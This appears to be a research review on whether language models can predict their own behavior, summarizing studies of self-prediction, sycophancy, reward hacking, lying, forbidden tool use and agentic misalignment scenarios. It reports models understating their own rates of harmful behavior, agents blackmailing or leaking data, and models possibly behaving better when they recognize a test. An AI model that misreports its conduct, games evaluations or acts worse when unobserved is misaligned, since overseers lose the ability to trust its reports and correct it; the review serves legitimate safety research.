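| Source of the questions | Exam questions with a planted hint | Unexpected behavior, mostly in real conversations |
| What the predictor sees | The question and the hint | The whole transcript, including the target's response, and a proposed edit |
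| What it must answer | Whether the answer changes, and to what | Yes or no |
| How researchers decide the correct answer | The target's most likely answer with and without the hint | How often the behavior occurs in repeated responses |
| What they train | A copy of the target, and another model, to predict the original target | The same |
| Self-advantage | Large for Qwen, none for Llama | None for either |

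Karvonen and colleagues are uncertain what explains the conflict. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues had not found it with hints either. They also suggest that a broad range of questions may require more training data, because both models would have to learn how the target generally behaves before the target could start to benefit from information about itself. The models would have much less to learn first with one planted hint and four possible answers.

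Both experiments used models of the same size and had a finetuned copy predict the original model, so neither choice explains the conflicting results. Karvonen and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-8B whose ordinary behavior stayed almost unchanged, and its predictions were no more accurate.

Llama's poor performance in the hint task is a more promising explanation. Qwen's 48-point lead was over a model that had hardly learned to answer the questions, whereas both outside models in the later experiment came close to Opus or matched it. On this view the two results barely conflict, because only one of the experiments compared Qwen with a capable outside model. General ability would also explain why, in Binder and colleagues' study, the stronger GPT-4o predicted Llama slightly better than Llama predicted itself.

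The experiments also differ in how much an outsider can see. A reader of the transcript about random numbers can notice the names "max" and "min" and guess that they misled the model. A hinted exam question is harder for an outsider to judge, because the outsider needs to know what the target would have answered without the hint, which depends on what the target remembers. Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's internal activity had a small advantage over another model's on this kind of factual question.

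Self-simulation is also easier in the hint task, because a model can work out a one-letter answer internally. It can't easily predict how often it would make a certain mistake in long responses to an edited prompt. This difference would explain an advantage in the hint task, but not why Binder and colleagues failed to find one.

Running the test with two models on hints, using Karvonen and colleagues' training data, would help separate these explanations. They tested their self-trained models on hints but report no result for an outside model with the same training.

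### A large lead on moral verdicts

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) comes closer to this experiment. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behavior, and trained two larger models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, on the same data about Qwen. They then tested all three on 1,500 Reddit dilemmas in which a user stated an opinion. In one, the poster had not tipped when picking up food. Qwen said the poster was not in the wrong in 14 of 15 attempts, but after the user said the poster was in the wrong, Qwen agreed in 4 of 5.

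The predictors saw the conversation and had to say whether Qwen's conclusion would change if the user had given no opinion. Qwen's AUC was 0.863, while the other models scored between 0.59 and 0.63, depending on their training settings. General ability is unlikely to explain this gap, since the other models were larger than Qwen.

The trained outsiders may still have been poor predictors. GLM-5.3, another outside model, was not trained on Qwen's behavior, yet its AUC of 0.697 on a smaller set of 400 dilemmas was higher than either trained outsider's on the full set. In a separate test about the content of Qwen's next response, the trained outsider was right 43% of the time, GLM-5.3 48% and Qwen 63%. The outsiders seem to have learned very little from training on Qwen's record, so the real self-advantage is probably smaller than the measured gap of more than 0.2. The researchers also did not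 swap the models' roles or include an outsider closely related to Qwen.

Qwen could gain even a large and reliable lead on this test by judging the dilemma again while ignoring the user's opinion, then comparing the result with the verdict in the conversation. Its second judgment would usually match its own neutral verdict better than another model's judgment would. Qwen could then report correctly that the opinion had changed its answer without any record of the opinion's influence at the time.

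## Predicting sycophancy, lying and other harmful behavior: the study of nine evaluations

A statement like "I don't give in to pressure" describes a model's behavior across many conversations, whereas Qwen's prediction of whether a verdict would change without the user's opinion concerns only one. In September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar published a broad test of whether models can predict how often they behave in a certain way, using nine evaluations and fifteen prediction methods.

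The study tested nine models. Six are small and medium-sized models from Meta, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, and three are what the study classes as frontier models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It ran each frontier model with and without written reasoning and counted the two settings as separate entries, for a total of twelve entries from six companies.

Each evaluation consists of several conditions. A condition is a type of situation in which the researchers measured how often the behavior occurred.

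| Evaluation | Behavior | What counts as a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandoning a correct exam answer when the user disagrees | An exam subject |
| Reward hacking | Choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points | An exam subject |
| Capability | Answering exam questions correctly | An exam subject |
| DiscrimEval | Treating applicants differently by demographic group in decisions about loans, jobs or parole | A type of decision and a demographic group |
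| MASK | Asserting something the model does not believe, under pressure from its instructions | A topic and a style of pressure |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under growing pressure | A task |
| τ²-bench, policy | Breaking an airline's rules while serving a customer | A task |
| τ²-bench, transfer | Handing that customer over to a human | A task |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die | A scenario with a particular goal and threat |

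In the last four evaluations, the model acts as an agent with a task to carry out, and models generally predicted their behavior in these even less well than in the other five.

### Measuring and scoring: Llama-3.3-70B under pushback

The sycophancy evaluation has 20 exam questions in each of 57 subjects, and the user pushes back by insisting that a different option is correct. The researchers count only the questions that the model answered correctly at first:

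rate of giving in = correct answers abandoned / correct answers given at first

If Llama-3.3-70B gets 15 anatomy questions right and then abandons 6 of those answers, its rate for anatomy is 40%. Each method's score is the correlation between its estimated rates and the measured ones.

A correlation rewards a method for getting the pattern right, whatever the level. Suppose a model gives in 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in three subjects and predicts 5%, 10% and 15%. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the predictions are 30 points too low on average. The researchers measured that error separately:

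signed bias = average of (predicted rate − measured rate)

When asked how often it would give in, Llama answered 0% for every subject. The researchers gave this a score of zero because a constant answer doesn't show in which subjects a model gives in more often. When Llama saw the exact questions along with the user's pushback, its predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with its behavior. The cross-model behavior mean, which is the average rate at which the *other* models gave in on each subject, had a correlation of 0.37 with Llama's behavior, even though it uses no data from Llama.

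Even a perfect predictor could not reach a correlation of 1, because 20 questions measure a rate imprecisely. If a model's true rate is 30%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 10 points. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach in spite of this. To estimate it, the researchers simulated repeat measurements of each model and checked how well the repeats agreed:

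noise ceiling = √(correlation between repeat measurements)

If the repeats correlate at 0.81, the ceiling is 0.90, so a score of 0.45 is half the maximum possible. The researchers excluded combinations of model and evaluation if the ceiling was below about 0.71 or the behavior never varied, which left 93 of the 108.

They also guarded against choosing their methods to fit the results. They used 34 of the exam subjects to select the wording and settings for each method, and held back the other 23 for a final test, which they scored only once. Before scoring it, they wrote down 13 results they expected. Nine occurred as predicted, one did in part, and three did not.

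### Predictions with more and more information

The methods differ in how much information the predictor has and whose behavior the question is about. Each way of asking a model about itself has a control that provides the same information but doesn't rely on the model's knowledge of itself. The table shows average correlations over all nine evaluations, except for methods that use measured histories, which the researchers did not use for agentic misalignment.

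| Information available | Model predicts itself | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | Same question about AI agents in general: 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | Outside analyst with the same record: 0.28 |
| The exact questions from the evaluation | 0.24 | Same question about AI agents in general: 0.28 |
| The exact questions from the evaluation | 0.24 | Other models' answers about themselves: 0.35 |
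| Other models' measured behavior | not applicable | Cross-model behavior mean: 0.53 |

The models could barely predict their own behavior from a description alone. They did better, at 0.22, when asked in which of two situations they were more likely to act as described. This question doesn't require a model to state an incriminating rate, but the researchers think the answers still reflect general knowledge about AI assistants.

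In the next version, a model saw its own record, such as how often it had given in on other exam subjects. The outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, made better predictions than the model from the same record, by 0.10 on average (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.19), whereas a model with privileged access might be able to use the record better than an outsider could.

Sonnet 4 may simply be better at reading records. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had each of the six smaller models read its own record and those of the other five. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's. Telling the model whose record it was reading made no difference either.

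Showing a model the exact questions gives it the best opportunity to use self-simulation, because the task is then much closer to predicting a single response than to stating a general tendency. The model sees one exam question and the user's reply, estimates how likely it is to give in, and repeats this for up to 20 questions. Its prediction is the average of these estimates. Even so, the models did no better than when they answered the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The difference was 0.03 in favor of the generic-agent question, with an interval from 0.10 in its favor to 0.03 against it.

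The two highest scores in the table, 0.35 and 0.53, rely on information that a model predicting its own behavior doesn't have. The 0.35 comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels out some of their individual errors. The 0.53 is the cross-model behavior mean, which comes from running other models on the same evaluation. The researchers therefore use this mean to separate what models share from what is specific to one model, and don't treat it as a standard that self-predictions have to beat.

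### Whose behavior do the answers fit?

A direct test of self-knowledge compares each model's answers with every model's behavior. If Llama has self-knowledge, its answers should match its own behavior more closely than they match Gemini's. On the test split, answers based on the exact questions had an average correlation of 0.27 with the answering model's own behavior and 0.25 with other models' behavior, a self-advantage of 0.02. Answers to the generic-agent question showed a similar advantage.

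On the data used to select the methods, models seemed to predict themselves better than they predicted others, by 0.21 on PropensityBench and 0.17 on Capability. On the test split, these differences were −0.11 and 0.03. Without the test split, the researchers could have reported self-knowledge in two areas where the result did not replicate.

Another analysis of the selection data suggests how some of that early advantage arose. The smaller models saw exam questions and predicted how well a named model would do. When the named model was a different one, their predictions fit their own performance (0.28) better than that model's (0.21). Binder and colleagues' models showed the same tendency after training. Blandfort and Pawar think that reading a question triggers the model's own way of answering it, and that this affects its prediction whichever model the prediction is about. They regard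 this as privileged information "of a kind", but not as self-knowledge.

It also points to a weakness in the generic-agent control. A model might predict what AI agents in general would do by working out what it would do itself. Its answers to the two questions would then predict its behavior equally well, even if both drew on the model's own workings. The researchers addressed part of this problem by rewriting the descriptions so that "you" did not appear before the final question. With the exact exam items, correlations were 0.37 for questions about the model itself and 0.38 for questions about AI in general. Rewriting can't stop a model from using its own reaction as a guide to other models' behavior. But if models did this often, and behaved differently from one another, their answers should still have fit their own behavior noticeably better than that of other models.

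### How much of the behavior was peculiar to one model

A self-advantage of 0.02 would mean very little if all the models behaved alike. To estimate how much there was for a model to know about itself, the researchers calculated the share of its behavior that the other models' behavior does not explain:

model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here *r_pool* is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the other models' average rates, and *c* is the noise ceiling. Squaring the ratio gives a share of the variation.

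Suppose a model's correlation with the other models' average is 0.855 and the ceiling is 0.90. The ratio is 0.95, and its square is about 0.90, so about 90% of the reliable variation across conditions is common to the models. The remaining 10% or so is the model-specific share, the only part that could reflect something peculiar to this model.

That is roughly the figure for reward hacking, so finding no self-advantage there is very weak evidence that a model lacks self-knowledge. The table gives the results for the five evaluations without agentic tasks, starting with those where models differ most. Every prediction except the cross-model behavior mean uses the exact questions.

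| Evaluation | Model-specific share | About itself | About AI agents in general | Other models about themselves | Cross-model behavior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscrimEval | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Sycophancy | intermediate | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| MASK | intermediate | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Reward hacking | about 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Capability | about 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.83 |

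DiscrimEval provides the most informative negative result. Models differ greatly in which groups they favor and in which decisions, so self-knowledge could have improved the predictions. But questions about the model itself and questions about AI agents in general predicted its behavior equally well. However, only seven of the twelve entries behaved consistently enough on DiscrimEval to be included. The results for sycophancy and lying are weaker evidence against self-knowledge.

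Capability is the only one of the five on which models did better when asked about themselves than about AI agents in general, and the lead was just 0.03. Capability is also a poor test of self-knowledge, because to predict whether it will answer correctly, a model has to know the right answer as well as its own.

The share is only a rough guide. It depends on which other models are in the study, because adding a close relative of Llama would reduce the share of Llama's behavior that looks peculiar to it. The share is also an upper limit on what a model could report, because a model may have stable quirks that no process inside it could put into words.

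### A favorable bias

Asking models about themselves rather than about AI agents in general did not make their answers fit their own behavior better, but it did lower their estimates on the six evaluations of harmful behavior. Models that had only a description gave estimates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general (95% confidence interval 11 to 19). With the exact questions, the difference was 9 points (7 to 12).

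Whether models give higher or lower estimates for themselves than for AI agents in general seems to depend on which answer looks better. On Capability, where a high rate reflects well on a model, they gave higher estimates for themselves. On DiscrimEval, where neither a high nor a low score looks better, the wording of the question made little difference.

The next table shows how many percentage points the average estimate was above or below the measured rate when the models had only a description.

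| Evaluation | Estimate about itself | Estimate about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −8 | +5 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 |
| MASK (lying) | −34 | −19 |
| Capability | −8 | −15 |

The more flattering estimate was sometimes the more accurate one. On reward hacking, models estimated their own average rate almost correctly and greatly overestimated the rate for AI agents in general. Across all the evaluations, estimates from a description were on average 19 points too low when models were asked about themselves and 7 points too low when they were asked about AI agents in general. Asking about AI agents in general therefore removed most of the tendency to underestimate, but it did not make individual estimates more accurate. Their typical error, counting overestimates and underestimates alike, was 27 points, compared with 25 when models were asked about themselves.

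Models underestimated their own rate of a behavior more when the behavior sounded worse. In one version of the reward hacking question, the researchers stated explicitly that the behavior meant picking a wrong answer for points. With that wording, the average rate that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted for itself fell from 75% to 0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 44% to 8%.

One explanation is that models interpret "Would you?" as asking for their policy and "Would a capable AI?" as asking how often something happens. When the smaller models answered both questions about the same item, they gave exactly 0 for themselves and a nonzero answer for a capable AI in 27% of cases, and the reverse in 3%. A model that replies "I would not" may be stating a rule it was trained to endorse rather than predicting what it would do.

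Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison between the two questions after seeing the test results, so it is exploratory. But they had predicted in advance that self-reports would be too low, and this held on all eight evaluations they had specified. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) found a similar pattern for altruism. The 24 models it tested rated their own altruism at 77.5% on average in a questionnaire but behaved altruistically in 65.6% of choices. The study didn't include a question about a generic agent, so it can't show whether the models overestimated themselves in particular or AI models generally. Questionnaire scores and rates of choices also measure somewhat different things.

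### The signal that survives the controls

The researchers also tested whether a model's answers contain information that other models' behavior doesn't provide. Suppose the other models give in on 35% of anatomy questions and 20% of history questions, while Llama gives in on 50% and 10%. Llama's answers would add information if they tended to be higher in subjects like anatomy, where it gives in more than the others' rates would suggest, and lower in subjects like history, where it gives in less. A partial correlation measures this by removing from both the answers and the behavior what the other models' average accounts for.

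The partial correlation was 0.04 for self-reports from a description, with an interval that included zero, and 0.12 for answers based on the exact questions (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). The second result came mainly from DiscrimEval, at 0.15, and sycophancy, at 0.21, although the researchers had not specified the sycophancy result in advance. A partial correlation of 0.12 accounts for only about 1.4% of the remaining variation. Its confidence interval may also be too narrow, because it treats each combination of model and evaluation as independent, even though many share a model.

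This remaining signal could come from self-knowledge or from a careful reading of the questions. The other models' average is an imperfect summary of how AI models behave, so a model could correct for something the average missed without any self-knowledge, for example by detecting that a wrong option is unusually persuasive.

A more specific test gave a negative result. For each condition, the researchers took the difference between a model's answer about itself and its answer about AI agents in general. They then checked whether this difference was larger where the model showed the behavior more often than the other models did on average. If the word "you" prompts a model to use knowledge about itself, the two should be correlated. In four versions of the test, the correlation was between −0.03 and 0.05, and every interval included zero. The two sets of answers were far from identical,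 so the question did affect which situations a model considered riskier, but these changes did not match the ways its behavior differed from that of other models.

This comparison is better evidence than the partial correlation because it isolates the effect of asking about the model itself. It doesn't exclude a small effect, since the interval for the most favorable version ran from −0.02 to 0.13. It could also miss self-knowledge, because a model that uses its own reactions to answer both questions would show no difference.

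### No clear improvement in frontier models

Blandfort and Pawar compared frontier and smaller models only on Sycophancy, Capability, Reward hacking and DiscrimEval, because some frontier models behaved so uniformly in the agentic evaluations that there was no variation to predict. Correlations for the frontier models' self-reports were 0.02 higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so the study could have missed a substantial difference in either direction. The researchers had planned to claim that larger models had no meaningful advantage only if the interval stayed below 0.05. It didn't, so they reported only that they had detected no advantage.

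With the exact questions, the frontier models scored 0.36 and the smaller models 0.32. Removing the model itself from the question did not lower the frontier models' score, and their answers fit the smaller models' behavior about as well as their own behavior. Across all twelve entries, more capable models tended to give more accurate self-reports (a correlation of 0.48), but with so few entries this could easily be chance.

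Written reasoning produced more visible gains, though not in self-knowledge. It raised the score for item-by-item predictions by 0.06 for GPT-5.5 and 0.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the score for the generic-agent question by 0.26 and 0.28. Claude Sonnet 5 became slightly less accurate on both. Reasoning seems to have helped GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro work out how an AI would respond, since their scores rose at least as much when the question was not about them.

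### Ignorance or misreporting

Llama's constant answer of 0% has two possible explanations. It may lack information about its tendency to give in, or its training may discourage it from stating the information it has. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two.

The researchers also tried ways of asking that make an admission less conspicuous. One was a list experiment, which survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. In some runs, the model sees a short list of behaviors and states only how many it would engage in. In others, the list also includes the sensitive behavior. The difference between the average counts estimates how often the model would engage in the sensitive behavior, and no single answer contains an admission. On four evaluations with the six smaller models, these estimates had an average correlation of 0.00 with the models' actual behavior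 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.10).

Informal wording and slang sometimes led models to admit more, but rarely made their answers more accurate. The clearest exception was Llama 4 Maverick on PropensityBench. It usually answered 0% for every condition, but when the question was in slang and included a remark that such behavior is common, its answers correlated with its actual behavior at 0.47. The same wording did not help the other models. So at least one model could give informative answers that it didn't normally give, but without an outside comparison we can't tell whether the information was about that model or about AI agents generally.

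On sycophancy, some models consistently rated themselves as most resistant in the subjects where they gave in most. Ordinary scoring rates such answers lower than uninformative ones, but they can be useful if the reversal is known. The researchers used some subjects to determine whether a model's answers needed reversing, then applied the correction to other subjects. When models compared pairs of exact questions, the correction raised their score from 0.23 to 0.35. For most other evaluations and methods, it made predictions slightly worse.

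The measured behavior can also depend on details that a general question leaves out. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) observes that each sycophancy benchmark fixes its own wording for the user's pushback, and that changes in framing can alter the measured rate considerably. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the permitted length of a reply matters too. When models had no room to finish reasoning, caving in and correcting a real mistake behaved like a single tendency to change the answer, but with more room they behaved like separate tendencies. A model asked in general terms how often it gives in may therefore base its answer on a different kind of conversation from the one tested. This could explain some of the poor self-reports based on descriptions, but not the results with exact questions, which included the user's pushback.

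### Related studies and the effect of training

No direct replication or published reply appears to exist yet. Two other studies, each with 25 models, also found that self-reports are a poor guide to behavior. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that models' self-reports often failed to predict how their behavior ranked against that of other models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that self-reports barely tracked human ratings of the models' open-ended responses. It suggests that training gives models a consistent way of describing themselves as helpful assistants without making their behavior match. Both studies support Blandfort and Pawar's general conclusion but don't test the same claim, because they compare models with one another, whereas Blandfort and Pawar compare situations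 within a single model.

There is also some evidence that self-descriptions and behavior depend on different things inside a model. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) altered models' internal activity using patterns derived from descriptions of a trait. This changed the models' self-reported attitude to risk, but almost never changed the risks they took.

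*The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) examined whether a model's self-description contains enough information for another model to act like it. Ten models described themselves, and other models received those descriptions as instructions before making 110 choices between two options. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, unrelated models scored about 0.89 without a description, and descriptions did not improve the score on average. When the instructions instead listed the answers that the model being imitated had given to the same 110 questions, the score was about 0.96.

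The other models could follow a description in principle. When the researchers assigned a model explicit preferences, its self-description transferred those preferences almost as well as the original instructions did. The failure of ordinary self-descriptions doesn't show that the models lacked self-knowledge, because descriptions based on a record of the model's actual choices did not help on average either. A short text may be a poor way to convey this kind of detail.

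A more serious limitation of the study of nine evaluations is that its main results come from models with no special training in self-prediction, whereas Binder and colleagues' models gained their lead only after such training. The negative results therefore describe the models people ordinarily use and can't show what training might achieve. Blandfort and Pawar did finetune each of four models on its own behavior, but the improvements did not carry over broadly to other kinds of prediction.

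*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also tested trained models and, like the comparison by Karvonen and colleagues, found that neither Llama nor Qwen had a consistent advantage on its own behavior. Success depended at least as much on the explaining model's general ability as on whether the behavior was its own.

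## Why the advantage may disappear in high-stakes or unfamiliar situations

Binder and colleagues found that models had an advantage in predicting their own responses when those responses were a few words long and nothing was at stake. Someone deciding whether to let an AI agent handle a company's email needs to know how it will behave over dozens of steps, in situations nobody has tested, where misconduct could do serious harm. There are several reasons to expect a smaller advantage there, or none, though only some of them have experimental support and the rest are conjecture.

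### Responses too long to simulate

Binder and colleagues also had models predict their own longer responses, using the same method as for short ones. In one test, a model had to name the main character of a 500-word detective story it had not yet written. In others, it had to predict whether its review of a film would be positive or negative, and whether its reply to a question would contain up to 10 words, 11 to 20, or more. Most models did no better than a baseline of always giving the most common answer.

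Models that rely on self-simulation should fail in this way. The detective's name may come after thirty other tokens, each of which affects what follows, and the model has to answer without working through the story first.

The experiments showed that models fail on long responses, but the researchers did not test this explanation for the failure, and some of their results don't fit it. Models also failed to predict whether their one-letter answers to exam questions would be correct, though that task is harder because it requires knowing the right answer. A film review often reveals its verdict in the opening sentence, so a model might not need to simulate much of the review to predict the verdict. The researchers left these properties out of the main comparison with M2, reasoning that a model that can't predict something at all can't show an advantage in predicting it.

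Agentic tasks are much longer still. In the airline evaluation that Blandfort and Pawar used, the model deals with a customer, played by another language model, for up to 40 steps. To simulate a whole run, the model would have to predict the customer's replies as well as its own actions, and one early error could make the rest of the simulation irrelevant.

### Unfamiliar tests of self-knowledge

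A model also has to apply what it learned in training to situations unlike the training examples. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own behavior, then gave it other tests that seem to require self-knowledge. For comparison, they trained another copy of GPT-4o on similar tasks with examples in the prompt, so that it could learn the form of the tasks without using self-knowledge.

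One test was the Situational Awareness Dataset, which measures what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. One part, Predict Tokens, closely resembles the self-prediction training.

| Score | Original GPT-4o | Comparison copy | Copy trained on self-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Predict Tokens only | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.41 |

The training greatly improved performance on the part that resembled it but barely improved performance overall. It also did not clearly improve three other abilities that self-knowledge might support: deliberately scoring below the model's real ability, coordinating with another copy of the model, and hiding messages that only a copy could read.

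These results show that the training transferred poorly in one model. They don't show that a self-advantage disappears in unfamiliar situations, because the tests did not compare GPT-4o's predictions about itself with an outsider's. An unfamiliar situation makes prediction harder for the outsider too. M2 relies on a record of M1's behavior, which is less useful for situations unlike those in it, whereas self-simulation needs no record. The self-advantage that Binder and colleagues measured persisted when the kind of prompt changed modestly, for instance from sequences of countries to animals. For short responses, a new situation might even increase the self-advantage, although this is also conjecture.

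### Single responses and rates

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model has trouble predicting how often it will deceive mainly because it doesn't represent that rate internally. When a model predicts a single response, it can compute that response in a forward pass, so training only has to teach it to report a property of the response. But its rate of deception across thousands of situations depends on what it would do in each one, and no single forward pass computes that. On this account, training can only make the model memorize a number for each type of question, which won't help with new types.

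The researchers offer this as an interpretation of an experiment in which they finetuned four models on records of the models' own behavior. The models answered yes-or-no questions from 151 categories, and each model received a gap score for each category. For example, a model that endorses short-term gain in 70% of the questions where "yes" endorses it, but in only 45% of those where "no" does, has a gap of 25 points. Raw rates of agreement are similar from model to model, but the gaps have little in common, so a model can't predict its gap from general knowledge about AI assistants.

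In training, a model saw a few questions of one type and had to predict how many out of 100 such questions it would answer "yes" to. The correct reply was its own measured rate, such as 83. It was then tested on 40 categories left out of the training.

| Model | Correlation with own gap, before training | Correlation with own gap, after training | Average change in the gap itself |
|---|---|---|---|
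| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting a rate, at least for this family of questions. But the last column shows that training a model to describe its behavior also changed the behavior. Suppose a model gives in to users 40% of the time, and training teaches it to answer "40" but also lowers the rate to 25%. The answer is then accurate only for the model as it was before training. A second round of training could correct the answer but change the behavior again, so the process works only if the stated and actual rates eventually converge.

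Blandfort and Pawar conclude that Llama, whose behavior changed most, partly describes an earlier version of itself. Their figures clearly show the change in behavior but support this conclusion less strongly, because Llama's predictions fit its own gap better than Qwen's or DeepSeek's fit theirs.

The researchers also checked whether the training helped on four of their nine evaluations. On DiscrimEval, which measures unequal treatment of demographic groups, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behavior rose by 0.22. But predictions based only on other models' behavior also improved, by 0.13, because training had made Llama behave more like those models. Only the remaining 0.09 could be new self-knowledge. The same subtraction leaves 0.29 for Gemma, 0.14 for DeepSeek and 0.07 for Qwen. The Llama and Qwen figures deserve little weight because both models behaved so inconsistently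 on DiscrimEval that the study's reliability filter excluded them from its fuller comparison.

Elsewhere the effects were inconsistent. On PropensityBench, where a model under pressure can use a forbidden tool, the score for predictions based on the exact scenarios rose from 0.12 to 0.72 for Gemma but fell from 0.51 to −0.13 for Llama.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether Binder-style training on 30,000 questions about properties of single responses improved predictions of rates.

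| Model | Accuracy on single responses | Rates, from a description (correlation) | Rates, from the exact questions (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.40 → 0.33 |

This is good evidence that a model can become much better at predicting single responses without becoming better at predicting how often it behaves in a certain way. The experiment had no M2, so it can't show how much of the improvement in the first column came from a self-advantage.

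The forward-pass explanation is less certain than the result. Plunkett and colleagues found that models could report, with moderate accuracy, the weights behind their trained choices. Each weight affects many decisions, so at least some lasting tendencies seem to be represented inside a model in a form it can report. The explanation also does not easily account for the predictions based on exact questions. For these, the model estimated its behavior on one question at a time and the researchers averaged its estimates, so it never had to represent a rate. Yet its estimates matched its own behavior hardly better than they matched other models' behavior.

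Blandfort and Pawar propose several tests that they have not run. The most direct is to train a simple classifier to recover a model's rates from its internal activity. If the classifier succeeded, the information would be present in the model, but the model would be failing to report it.

### An act done once in 1,000 runs

Suppose an agent with access to a company's email leaks a confidential file once in every 1,000 runs. If a user asks whether it would leak the file, a model that simulates its likeliest response will say no. That is the right answer for 999 runs out of 1,000. But if customers run the agent a million times, the number of leaks to expect is:

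1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

If a model leaks information in 0.1% of cases, both the model and an outside predictor can be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting that it won't. Even a model that foresaw every leak would beat this most-common-answer baseline by only 0.1 percentage points. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of self-advantage for rare behavior, because it would show almost no advantage even if the model had an important one.

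A model might do better by simulating more than its most likely response. Binder and colleagues found that their trained models' predictions also reflected the second and third most likely behaviors, and they suggest that the models may simulate a whole distribution. If the email agent simulated its distribution perfectly and answered at temperature 1, it would admit to the leak about once in every 1,000 times someone asked. But the researchers sampled only 20 responses to each prompt, so the lowest frequency they could measure above zero was 5%. Their results don't show whether a model can detect a tendency as weak as 0.1%.

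The reason the act is rare also matters. The agent might have a 0.1% chance of leaking the file in every situation, or it might leak the file every time in one unusual situation, such as when a message appears to come from the chief executive at night, and never otherwise. In the second case, a model shown the message could simulate its response and correctly predict the leak. But if it were given only a general description of the job, it would predict that it doesn't leak files, because nothing in the description suggests such a message.

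Running the agent is not a complete solution either. Blandfort and Pawar tested each model 480 times on scenarios from Anthropic's agentic misalignment study, in which an AI agent can commit blackmail, leak secrets or let someone die. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-nano never did any of these things. But a model that misbehaved once in 1,000 runs would have a good chance of getting through 480 of them without a single incident:

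0.999⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 0.62

At a rate of 1,000 incidents in a million runs, it would take about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A model's denial and a clean record of 480 runs are both compatible with that rate.

### Imagined situations and live ones

When a model predicts its behavior from a description, the description may leave out whatever encourages misconduct during the task, such as an impatient colleague or a convenient tool. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's judgments about risky actions with what it did as an agent, using scenarios that contain no harmful instructions. In one, an AI system summarizes patient records for a crowded hospital. Staff press it to hurry, and it could work faster by sending the records to an outside service. Another model judged whether each agent took a risky action like this, and human reviewers agreed with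 it in 95% of 60 sampled cases.

| What GPT-4.1 had to do | How often it approved, chose or took the risky action |
|---|---|
| Judge whether the action was ethical | 3.25% |
| Choose between it and a harmless action, from a description | 13.5% |
| Carry out the task with tools | 20% |

GPT-4.1 took risky actions about six times as often as it approved of them. The experiment did not include self-predictions, but if GPT-4.1 had predicted its behavior by simulating its choice from the description, its estimate would have been 13.5%, about a third too low.

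Pressure may not fully explain the difference. An agent could use its tools up to ten times in a run, which gave it more chances to do something risky than a single choice did. However, when Chen and colleagues read 20 of the risky runs, they found that in 16 the agent had recognized the conflict between values and put something like speed or convenience first. This fits the idea that the demands of a live task change what a model does, although 20 runs are a small sample.

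Another problem is that a model's behavior can change when it recognizes that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Chen and colleagues told GPT-4.1 in some runs that the setting was real and its decisions had consequences, and in others that the scenario was fictional and only a test. It took a risky action in 21.25% of the "real" scenarios and 18.75% of the "fictional" ones. The difference is 10 scenarios out of 400, which they regard as meaningful. However, the rate also varied between 18.5% and 20.5% when the settings for randomness in the model's output were changed, so much of the difference could be chance. Telling a model that it is being tested is also different from the model working this out for itself.

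Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their methods can't detect evaluation awareness. The forbidden tools in their agentic tasks are conspicuous, and some frontier models may have behaved perfectly because they recognized that they were being tested.

If a model behaves differently when it is being tested, that would undermine any comparison between self-prediction and cross-prediction. For example, a model might never misuse a tool in tests but sometimes do so in ordinary work. If it predicts a rate of 0%, its prediction will match the test results, and an outside predictor that has learned from the same tests will make the same mistake. If the model truthfully said that it behaves worse when nobody is checking, researchers would mark it wrong because they would have only the test results to compare with its answer.

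### Predictions on agentic tasks

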